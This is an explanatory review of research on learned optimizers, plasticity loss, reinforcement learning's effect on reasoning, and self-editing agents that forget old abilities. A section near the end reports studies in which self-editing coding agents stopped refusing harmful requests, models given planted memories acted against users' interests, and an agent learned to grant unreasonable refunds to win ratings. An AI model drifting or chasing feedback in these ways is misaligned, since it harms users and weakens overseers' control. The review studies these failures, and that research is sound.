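Learned optimizers, which are training rules tuned by another training process, also have a known problem with learning rates that fall too soon, as in Chen and colleagues' ten-minute training programs. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behavior, can leave a network slower to learn or able to solve fewer problems. In these cases, as in pruning and distillation, an outside optimizer makes the changes, so they are only analogous to self-modification.

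### How a learned optimizer works

A neural network usually learns by gradient descent. At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves the weights a little way downhill:

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − αgₜ

Here φₜ is the network's weights at step t, gₜ is the gradient, and α is the learning rate. A learned optimizer replaces αgₜ with the output of a small neural network U, which has parameters θ of its own:

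φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − U(gₜ, …; θ)

The dots stand for other information, such as earlier gradients or the current loss. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, describe how researchers choose θ, a process known as meta-training:

1. Use the current rule to train a network for N steps.
2. Score the rule, usually by the network's average loss over the run or its loss at the end.
3. Adjust θ to improve the score.
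4. Repeat with many different networks and datasets.

Meta-training can take thousands of training runs, so researchers usually make N much smaller than the number of steps in a real run. The score then depends only on the early part of training.

### Why short runs favor small steps

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed what goes wrong when N is small. They analyzed a simple bowl-shaped loss, steep in some directions and shallow in others. In direction i, the loss has curvature hᵢ and the optimizer is at distance xᵢ from the lowest point. The gradient is noisy, as if the lowest point kept moving at random with variance σᵢ².

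Write Aᵢ for the average of xᵢ². Without momentum, which Wu and colleagues also analyze, one step changes it as follows:

Aᵢ → (1 − αhᵢ)²Aᵢ + α²hᵢ²σᵢ²

The first term shrinks as the optimizer moves toward the lowest point, and the second is the noise that the step adds. The expected loss is ½ Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ + σᵢ²). Setting its derivative to zero gives the learning rate that makes the loss as low as possible after one step:

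α = Σ hᵢ²Aᵢ / Σ hᵢ³(Aᵢ + σᵢ²)

Steep directions dominate this formula because of the powers of h. Once the optimizer has descended the steep directions, most of the remaining error there is noise, and a smaller α reduces it immediately. But a smaller α also slows progress in the shallow directions, where the optimizer may still be far from the minimum.

Suppose there are two directions, a steep one with h = 1, σ² = 1 and A = 1, and a shallow one with h = 0.01, no noise and A = 1,000. Excluding the noise that no optimizer can avoid, the loss starts at 5.5, of which 5 comes from the shallow direction. A rule that looks one step ahead starts with a learning rate of 0.55 and cuts it to 0.24 by the sixth step. For those six steps, it has a lower loss than a rule that keeps the rate at 1. But after 250 steps its loss is still about 2.6, compared with about 0.08 for a schedule that holds the rate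 at 1 for 240 steps and lowers it over the last ten.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps. The one-step rule, which also set the momentum, ended with a loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the final loss. The researchers call this effect short-horizon bias. Without noise, or when curvature and noise are the same in every direction, optimizing one step ahead also gives the best long-run result.

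Training real networks usually involves both. Wu and colleagues fitted learning-rate schedules for a small network that reads handwritten digits, using runs of 100 to 20,000 steps. When they continued the best 100-step schedule to 20,000 steps, the final training loss was more than 1,000 times higher than with the schedule fitted to the full run. The difference in classification error was smaller, but the network was still badly undertrained. When they also adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, it quickly fell to a very small value.

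The narrow objective caused this loss of later progress. Wu and colleagues gave the search enough time to optimize its score well. They warn against relying on a weaker search that happens to miss the bad settings, because improving the search would then make the trained network worse. A higher learning rate would raise the loss on the last step that counts, so the short-run score is better with a lower rate, even though that rate gives up later progress. An agent that tuned its own learning rule on brief trials could give up later progress in the same way, and its test results would look good at the time.

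### Longer runs in later learned optimizers

One remedy is to score a learned optimizer on complete training runs. Metz and colleagues did this with VeLO, using only the final loss. They meta-trained it first on runs of up to 20,000 steps and then on runs of up to 200,000, using a total of about 4,000 months of processor time. They also gave VeLO the fraction of the run completed as an input. VeLO learned to raise its step size early and then lower it gradually. The loss could level off or rise in the middle of a run, and it often dropped sharply just before the end.

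This moved the problem to longer runs without removing it. VeLO's advantage over ordinary optimizers shrank as runs approached 200,000 steps. On one task it did far better than the tuned alternative for about 150,000 steps, but its results got worse in runs of 200,000 or more. VeLO also had trouble continuing after its planned end. Metz and colleagues split training runs in two on 620 tasks and compared four ways of starting the second part. Simply continuing gave the worst result 52% of the time. An agent that expects to keep learning indefinitely has no planned end, so a learning rule like VeLO would suit it badly.

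*Celo* (2025) reports that lengthening the meta-training runs from 1,000 steps to 2,000 and then 5,000 gave progressively better results in runs of 10,000. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, found a simpler way to handle long runs. Their rule chooses the direction of each step, but the user sets its size, as with an ordinary optimizer. They meta-trained the rule for 4.5 hours on runs of at most 2,000 steps, then used it to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps. The rule beat both VeLO and a tuned version of AdamW, a widely used hand-designed optimizer, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps.

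Moudgil and colleagues say that the original Celo failed on large tasks because it learned the step-size schedule as well as the update direction. This fits Wu and colleagues' analysis, in which optimizing over a short horizon leads to poor choices of learning rate and momentum. With Celo2, a person sets the step size and can test it on a full training run.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, argue that meta-training still favors early steps because every practice run starts from a new random network. As a result, they say, the learned optimizer is trained mostly on steps it already handles well and seldom on the later steps where it fails. Their method, ELO, saves the network at its lowest loss and starts 80% of practice runs from a saved state. This change by itself made meta-training unstable, because errors accumulated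 when the optimizer had little training. So they had it imitate a hand-designed optimizer at first and gradually let it make updates on its own.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for two kinds of classifier after 50,000 training steps.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Small learned optimizer | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| Small learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
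| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |

Practicing later steps accounts for only part of the gains. When Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a small language model, imitation alone helped a great deal, and saved states added a further gain that grew later in training. Celo2 with ELO also beat Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better on one with 1.3 billion. Short-horizon bias therefore no longer prevents learned optimizers from handling long runs, although they still generalize less well across model sizes than the best hand-designed ones.

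### Networks that become worse at fitting new targets

A good training rule cannot help much if the network has become hard to train. This is a particular risk in reinforcement learning, where the network has to predict how much reward each action will lead to. Those predictions change whenever the agent finds a new source of reward or improves its play, so the network must fit a long series of different targets.

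Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured whether networks become worse at this. What they call "capacity" is closer to plasticity, because the number of parameters stays the same. Their test takes a network with its current weights, gives it a new target function f, trains it for a fixed number of steps, and measures the remaining error:

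error = E over f and x of (g(x) − f(x))²

Here g is the network after the extra training and x is an input. A higher error means lower plasticity. The test is fairer when the targets are unrelated to the agent's task, because with targets from the task, a network that outputs zero for everything would look excellent in a game where the agent has never scored.

Lyle and colleagues first applied the test to 1,000 images of handwritten digits, training each network to match the outputs of 30 random networks, one after another. Small networks became steadily worse at fitting new targets. Networks with about a million parameters became better, so changing targets does not damage a network with ample capacity for the task. The researchers then took agents at different stages of learning to play Atari games and trained them on random targets. In most games, later versions were modestly worse at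 fitting these targets than earlier ones.

The damage was greatest where reward was sparse. To study this, Lyle and colleagues looked at a network's features, the outputs of its last hidden layer. They recorded the features for n = 5,000 game states in a matrix Φ, with one row per state, and counted how many independent directions the features used:

feature rank = number of singular values of Φ/√n that are greater than ε

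A singular value measures how much the features vary along one direction, and ε is a small cutoff. If the rank is low, many states look almost the same to the last layer, and the network cannot quickly learn to value them differently. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very few rewards, the rank fell over time, and for one type of agent it collapsed. In Pong, where points are frequent, the rank did not consistently decline. In difficult games, agents with low feature rank scored less than half as much as an average human.

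A network can fit a long series of zero rewards by giving the same output for every state, so training does little to keep the states distinct. When the agent finally finds a reward, it needs the distinctions it has lost. The training objective did not account for their possible future usefulness.

The remedy that Lyle and colleagues propose holds some features near their starting values. They add ten extra outputs to the network, record what those outputs were before training, and penalize the network for moving away from them:

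penalty = Σᵢ (gᵢ(x; θₜ) − βgᵢ(x; θ₀))²

Here gᵢ is an extra output, θ₀ and θₜ are the network's starting and current parameters, and β, set to 100, amplifies the starting values. Adding this penalty to Rainbow, a strong Atari agent, improved its results on average across 57 games, mostly in games where it had played much worse than people. With the penalty, a simpler agent that had never scored in Montezuma's Revenge overtook the standard Rainbow agent in that game. The simpler agent still explored mostly by making occasional random moves, so limited exploration had not been the only obstacle.

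The penalty made Rainbow learn more slowly in some games, including Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown. In the original network, then, preserving the starting features used capacity that could have gone to the current game, so losing some of them was partly shedding. In Montezuma's Revenge, losing them lowered the agent's score, so the loss was a training failure even by the agent's own objective. Changing targets caused the decline on the digit images, and the lack of reward made the decline in Montezuma's Revenge much worse.

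### Loss of plasticity in language models

Later work found the same problem in many kinds of network. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026), Dohare and colleagues (2024) found that plasticity loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and earlier in smaller networks. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, periodically gives new random weights to units that are rarely active. This restores some of the network's initial flexibility, whereas Lyle and colleagues' penalty is meant to prevent its loss.

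Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether language models lose plasticity on ordinary text. Their models had 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy so that earlier tests gave the model no head start on Vietnamese. The test measures a model's ability to learn something new, which is separate from forgetting what it has already learned, a common problem for agents that edit themselves.

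At first, learning other languages usually made Vietnamese easier. The largest model's score improved by more than 1.5%. Eventually every model became slower to learn Vietnamese, the two smallest after the first cycle and an 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. This agrees with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a decline after about 9 trillion tokens, and the study found no consistent decline in models of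 that size after 2 trillion.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the same formula gives about 81 trillion tokens, but this is only a rough guess because the model would be over 300 times larger than any that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested. They describe the effect as relatively small, and differences between languages sometimes made it hard to detect. Their results suggest that large language models will probably lose plasticity after enough training, but do not show that this already limits the largest ones.

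Changing targets also explain only part of the decline. Three smaller models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages declined too, though the 27-million-parameter model took longer than it did when the languages alternated. After 475 billion tokens, rather than 320 billion, its results on Vietnamese became worse than in its first test. The researchers looked for a cause inside the networks and found larger weights, inactive units and attention heads that had become too focused or too diffuse. In one layer of a 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units were almost inactive. But none of these signs matched the decline in every model, and the 12-million-parameter model, which declined most, did not accumulate inactive units after the fifth cycle.

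The models were trained to predict the current text, and their objective didn't reward staying easy to train, so the decline looks like a gradual side effect of training. An agent that kept training on its own experience could lose plasticity in the same way, and it would need to test copies of itself on unfamiliar material to notice. Some mathematical models of self-modification address the separate question of whether an agent's changes to itself can make a task impossible to learn.

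### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a language model can solve

Reinforcement learning has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

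They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they collected n attempts, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@256. Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its pass@1 averages 6%, but with 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

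Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
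| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by about 15 points and pass@256 hardly changed. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 on the test problems rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4, while pass@1 on the training problems kept rising quickly. Most of the narrowing therefore came late, when the model was improving mainly on problems it had already practiced.

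The same pattern appeared in other models and in programming and visual problems. On a 2024 mathematics competition with 30 problems, a base model solved 23 with enough attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. On part of a programming test, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

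A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved in one test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Less varied answers do not fully explain the narrowing either. Raising the randomness of the trained model's output to match the base model's helped a little but did not eliminate the difference.

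Yue and colleagues suggest limited exploration as the main reason that training adds few new abilities. A language model can write an enormous number of different texts, so it mostly tries approaches it already favors. One common method, GRPO, scores each attempt by comparing its reward r with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If every attempt fails, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail about 92% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts from eight to 32 slightly improved pass@k at high k, which supports this explanation.

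Limited exploration explains why new solutions are rare, but the disappearance of old ones seems to have more to do with the narrow objective. Training rewards the average attempt, so preserving a solution that appears once in 100 tries adds little reward, and updates from other problems can make that solution even rarer. Keeping it would not lower the average reward, so losing it is closer to a side effect of training than to a sacrifice made for higher reward.

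### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

A model can gain new abilities while its pass@256 falls, if it loses more old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training and found that some initially unsolvable problems became solvable, but more became unsolvable. Updating the model only on initially unsolved problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the narrowing depends on how the model is trained and is not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

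What a model learns also depends on how long it is trained. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model answered correctly only after short training, though the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training had mostly taught it to present its answers properly, while longer training also modestly improved its reasoning. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model's success rate at writing small simulation programs jumped after about 200 training steps. It could then combine skills it had practiced only separately, succeeding on 60–70% of some new combinations, but its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a completely different kind of solution.

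*OMEGA* (2025), which tested mathematics, also found that models almost never succeeded when a problem needed a new kind of solution, but its models were much worse at combining skills than those in *RL Grokking Recipe*. *RL Grokking Recipe* attributes its better result to programming, where a model can often join two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

What a model learned before reinforcement learning also affects the result. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models' performance before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 512 attempts. The trained model kept its advantage at every number of attempts if the base model had already learned the separate skills that a task combined, but the base model caught up if it had instead memorized examples of the combined task. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language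 Models* (2025) found gains at 128 attempts only when the model had seen little of the task before and the training problems were just beyond what it could do.

These conditions explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which base models have already seen a lot of, whereas several studies that found new abilities used artificial tasks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable where it already succeeds but may produce new behavior near the limit of its competence.

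Outside help can raise that limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a teacher's guidance on a few problems that the model always failed, so that some attempts succeeded and could be rewarded. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But part of the improvement may come from the teacher's knowledge, much as in distillation, which Yue and colleagues found could extend the range of problems a model solves.

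Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving at least one problem that the base agent could not solve with any number of attempts, and treats greater reliability on other problems as improved efficiency. Taken literally, this standard is almost impossible to meet, because a model that gives every token some probability would eventually write any answer. Researchers therefore have to choose a limit, such as 128 or 1,024 attempts, and whether a solution counts as new may depend on that limit. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still describes the question as debated.

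An agent that can run a program against a set of tests can make 256 attempts and keep the one that passes, so losing rare solutions would reduce what it can do. The trained model is better for an agent that has to act once and can't try again.

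## Self-editing agents that lose old abilities

An agent built on a language model can keep changing after its developers have finished training it. It can rewrite four things:

- its workflow, meaning the prompts and control code that determine the order of its steps
- its skills, which are reusable instructions or small programs that it looks up during a task
- its memory, which holds notes on earlier tasks
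- its weights, if it can train further on data that it writes or selects

The first three belong to the agent's scaffold, which is everything around the language model that makes it an agent. In most of the experiments below, people chose the tasks and wrote the procedure for making changes, but a language model wrote the changes, so these cases are closer to self-modification than ordinary pruning or reinforcement learning are.

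Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested all four in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* and concluded that in every case, agents adapting to new tasks lost ability on old ones. Their evidence is much stronger for some of the four than for others.

### Longer workflows and worse results

The workflow test used customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A language model had sorted the tasks into simple and complex. The agent first developed a workflow on the simple tasks, then revised it for up to three rounds, using its failures on a fifth of the complex tasks. In one branch it could revise the workflow freely, while in the other it also received a summary of what had made the starting workflow successful, including its main objectives, the required form of its outputs and the mistakes it avoided. Yu and colleagues call this kind of safeguard capability-preserving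 evolution.

| Model | Test tasks | Ordinary self-editing (%) | With the preservation rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Simple | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | Complex | 23.9 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | Simple | 46.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | Complex | 22.8 | 26.7 |

These scores compare two agents that had both edited themselves. Yu and colleagues do not list the starting workflow's scores beside them, so the 11-point gap on simple tasks does not measure how much the first agent forgot. There were only 68 simple tasks, and with GPT-5.1 the percentages work out to 27 successes under ordinary self-editing and 35 with the rule. That difference could be chance, although GPT-5 nano's results differ in the same direction.

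If the agent had been trading ability on simple tasks for ability on complex ones, ordinary self-editing should have done better on the complex tasks. It never did, for either model or any of the three companies. Any ability the agent lost on simple tasks therefore looks like the result of erosion or error rather than shedding.

The workflows also grew longer while they performed worse. When a complex task failed, the model revising the workflow often added a step to check intermediate results. Each addition was reasonable, because a malformed result can ruin a long task. But the checks accumulated until the workflow rejected slightly unusual but valid actions, or ended conversations the agent could still have rescued. The preservation rule slowed this growth considerably. An agent can therefore become less capable even as its capacity, measured by the amount of code it has to work with,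 increases.

Additions can harm an agent even when it doesn't make them itself. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave agents a growing collection of tools, skills or specialist helper agents and retested them on tasks they had already attempted. The agents still had everything the old tasks required, but their performance on those tasks fell by 12.1% as tools accumulated, 13.8% with skills and 46.4% with helper agents. People made these additions, so the result applies to self-modification only by analogy, but a self-editing agent that kept everything it made would face the same problem of finding the right item in a larger collection.

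Memory can have a similar effect. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent that kept adding to its memory without consolidating it improved at first, then declined until it did worse than it had with no memory.

### Skills, memory and weights

In the skill test, Yu and colleagues' agent worked through 500 practice problems each in algebra, geometry and number theory, in that order. It could store at most 30 skills. When the store was full, the ordinary version dropped its least-used skills, so new number theory skills gradually pushed out geometry skills that had been useful. Under the preservation rule, the agent merged similar skills to make room and protected those with a good record. The table gives accuracy after all three subjects.

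| Model | Self-editing | Algebra (%) | Geometry (%) | Number theory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Ordinary | 84.3 | 58.9 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | With the rule | 85.9 | 59.3 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 82.6 | 50.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | With the rule | 84.4 | 51.1 | 76.1 |

The geometry differences are less than half a point, too small to distinguish from chance with at most 1,000 test problems. The rule helped most in number theory, which the agent had just learned and had no time to forget. So the rule seems to have given the agent a better collection of skills in general, and these final scores are weak evidence that it prevented forgetting. Retesting GPT-4o mini on algebra after each stage gives better evidence, because accuracy kept declining under ordinary self-editing but stayed much steadier with the rule.

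The agent has only 30 places for skills, so an old skill takes up room that a new one could use. This makes the case closer to shedding than the workflow test was. But the agent chose what to remove only by how often it had used each skill, whereas deliberate removal would involve some judgment of the skill's value. Relying on a usage count has the same weakness as pruning a network based on recent text.

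The memory test compares the same agent's accuracy on old subjects before and after it works on a new one. The agent kept written notes on how to solve problems in counting and probability, prealgebra and number theory, then updated them while working on geometry. Across two models and the three old subjects, average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the agent protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful, accuracy fell only to 83.3%. The loss without this protection is about five answers in every 200, which is evidence of a small amount of forgetting.

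For weights, two small models trained themselves on medical questions about anatomy, then biochemistry, then dentistry. Each model wrote out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained on them. The preservation rule added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier subjects:

penalty = ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ,old is its value after the previous stage, and Fᵢ estimates how much performance on the earlier subjects depends on it. After all three subjects, the larger model scored 68.9% on anatomy without the penalty and 70.3% with it. The smaller model scored 29.4% without it and 30.5% with it. Since guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, the smaller model had little ability in anatomy to lose. In the other two subjects, scores with and without the penalty differed by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

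Saved versions of an agent from different stages of training suggest larger losses. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) reports that an agent's final version solved 2,808 tasks, while 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three of its saved versions. Luck probably accounts for part of this gap. If an agent never changed and had a 30% chance of solving a task, there would be about a 60% chance that at least three of ten saved versions solved it, but only a 30% chance that the final version did.

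### Why learning a new task can damage an old one

Yu and colleagues explain all four kinds of loss as interference. Suppose an agent's current state, such as its weights, is already as good for the old tasks as any nearby state. The old-task loss is then at the bottom of a valley, where its slope is zero. How much a small move hurts depends on how steeply the valley curves in that direction. A matrix H records this curvature. If the agent now takes a step of size η to improve on a new task whose gradient is g, its state changes by −ηg, and the old-task loss rises by approximately:

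increase = (η²/2) gᵀHg

For example, suppose the state consists of two numbers. Let H = diag(4, 0), so the old task is sensitive only to the first number. Let g = (1, 1), so lowering either number helps equally with the new task. Then gᵀHg is 4 × 1² + 0 × 1² = 4. With η = 0.1, the old-task loss rises by (0.01/2) × 4 = 0.02.

All of that damage comes from changing the first number. The agent could have moved only the second number, but twice as far, which would have helped about as much with the new task without harming the old one. A good preservation rule steers edits toward such changes.

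The damage from repeated edits grows faster than the number of edits. If the new task's gradient stayed the same for ten steps, the state would move ten times as far as in one step, and the old-task loss would rise by 2, which is 100 times the rise after one step.

Capability-preserving evolution adds a penalty, multiplied by a strength λ, to the new-task loss. Yu and colleagues prove that if the penalty covers every direction that affects the old tasks, the leading part of the old-task damage is at most proportional to 1/λ². A stronger penalty also makes the steps smaller, so the agent learns the new task more slowly.

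The formula fits weights best, since an agent can change them by tiny amounts. A workflow or a list of skills has no gradient in the ordinary sense, and deleting a skill is not a small step, so for these the mathematics is more of an analogy. The formula also assumes that the agent starts at its best on the old tasks. If it can still improve on them, an edit made for a new task could help with the old ones too.

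### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method that gives a model more control over its weights. The model reads a passage and writes training data based on it, such as a list of the passage's implications. It trains on this text and then answers questions without seeing the passage. Reinforcement learning teaches it to write data that leads to better answers.

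A 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7% of questions about a passage correctly before training on it. Training on data the model wrote itself raised this to 39.7%, or to 47.0% after reinforcement learning taught it to write better data. In a test on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose its own learning rate and number of training passes. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of its choices from 20% to 72.5%. However, the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a model could solve them with suitable training.

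Zweiger and colleagues then tested successive edits by giving the model a series of passages, letting it update its weights after each, and retesting it on all the earlier ones. As the edits accumulated, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. This decline is forgetting rather than a loss of plasticity.

The model probably forgot earlier passages because it learned them one after another, not because it lacked capacity. When the same kind of model trained on data from 200 passages together, it answered 43.8% of the questions, only about 3 points less than when it learned a single passage. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward depended only on questions about the current passage, so training did not reward it for writing data that would protect older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest changing the reward to penalize worse performance on earlier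 tasks.

### Losing safety behavior while keeping skills

An agent can also lose a behavior that its developers wanted while remaining good at its work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often coding agents refused to write harmful programs before and after self-editing. One agent built up a memory of strategies over three rounds of fixing software bugs. Another spent 20 rounds improving its workflow on ordinary programming problems. The last column gives the refusal rate after the researchers added a simple corrective instruction.

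| What the agent changed | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | With a corrective instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, generated three solutions and combined them by choosing the best. This step tended to favor the most detailed solution, so in one case it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message pretending to. More generally, success on programming problems did not depend on refusing harmful requests, so nothing in the agent's objective protected its tendency to refuse them.

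Whether this counts as a loss of capability depends on which tasks are tested. A test of coding skill might show an improvement, while a test that included recognizing dangerous requests would show a sharp decline. Neither agent lost the ability to write code, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6% for the agent with the new memory and from 54.4% to 83.1% for the one with the new workflow.

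A change to an agent's memory can stop it from behaving in a way it is still capable of. Shao and colleagues gave leading models invented records of past interactions in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which certain actions had earned good feedback. Several of the models then repeated such actions in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. None of the models did this without the records, so they could still behave properly.

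People wrote those records, so the test shows how easily a memory can mislead an agent but doesn't measure how often an agent would acquire such a memory. A similar failure did arise on its own in a simulation of 100 customer-service interactions. The agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe behavior jumped.

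Models that changed their own weights through self-training declined more gradually. Their safety scores fell over 200 steps of self-training on coding tasks, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. A computer-using agent that trained itself stopped avoiding phishing sites. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The instructions in the table also restored only part of what the agents had lost. Deleting the memory or returning to the old workflow should restore more, but the agent would also lose whatever it had gained.

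### Agents that mostly kept their old abilities

Self-editing does not always make an agent worse at old tasks. In Zheng, Xue and colleagues' *SEAGym* (2026), an agent edited its prompts, tools and control code during five passes through 80 tasks. It solved 34 of the tasks before editing itself and 43 afterward, gaining 13 and losing four.

The final result doesn't show that the agent failed badly partway through. After the fourth pass, it solved only six of the 80 tasks, because one of its edits had broken the code that assembled messages. A later edit repaired it. The agent practiced the same tasks in every pass, so it had a chance to notice and fix whatever it broke. In a second run, the agent trained only on exam questions, without the command-line tasks included in the first run. It reached 47.3% on unseen questions of the same kind after three passes, but its final version scored zero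 on every test. Both collapses were errors, because the edits left the agent unable to do the tasks it was trying to improve on.

Other agents lost little over short periods. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents learn one kind of trading task from two examples, then update themselves on three unrelated tasks. The researchers compared the drops in score with those of an agent that never edits itself, because even that agent's scores vary between attempts. Seven of the eight methods that updated a memory or a set of skills had smaller average drops than the unchanging agent. The eighth had larger drops, especially in its worst runs. Across methods, the losses were concentrated in a minority of runs.

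These agents made at most five updates each, and longer sequences can do far more damage. In *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised its skills over 1,000 rounds of tasks involving databases, operating systems and similar software. Its accuracy on old tasks fell from about 66% to 47.6%.

### How much preservation rules and rehearsal repair

Yi and colleagues compared several ways to prevent this loss. Replay means rehearsing stored examples of old tasks. Yu and colleagues' preservation rule limits how much the skills can change, and Yi's team tried it at two strengths. Yi's team also tested its own method, which attaches about eight tests to each skill. A language model writes them from records of the skill's past successes and failures, and rewrites the set every 50 rounds. Between rewrites, every new version of the skill has to pass the same tests. If it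 fails, the agent usually gets up to three chances to repair it before going back to the old version.

The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows the smallest share of the agent's future work that must be old tasks for a safeguard to raise its overall accuracy. If that share is p, accuracy rises when p times the points saved on old tasks is greater than (1 − p) times the points given up on new ones.

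| Method | Points lost on old tasks | Accuracy on new tasks (%) | Share of old tasks needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill editing | 18.7 | 62.4 | – |
| Replay | 13.1 | 58.5 | 41 |
| Preservation rule, weaker | 11.2 | 56.6 | 44 |
| Preservation rule, stronger | 7.9 | 49.1 | 55 |
| Reused tests, rewritten every 50 rounds | 7.3 | 60.9 | 12 |

Every method prevented much of the loss, but not all of it. The reused tests recovered about 60% of what ordinary editing lost, but they lowered scores on new tasks by 1.5 points and required about 14% more computation. The stronger preservation rule protected old tasks almost as well, but it would be worth using only if the agent expected more than half of its work to be old tasks. Otherwise, the agent would score higher overall by letting some old abilities decay. An ability's option value therefore depends partly on the method available for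 keeping it.

This result is less favorable to the preservation rule than Yu and colleagues' own workflow test, where the rule seemed to help with new tasks as well as old ones. The two studies differ in what the agent edited and for how long. In the workflow test, the rule also stopped the agent from adding harmful checks, so limiting its edits could have helped with new tasks too. The team that designed the reused tests ran the later comparison, and may have had more practice at getting good results from those tests.

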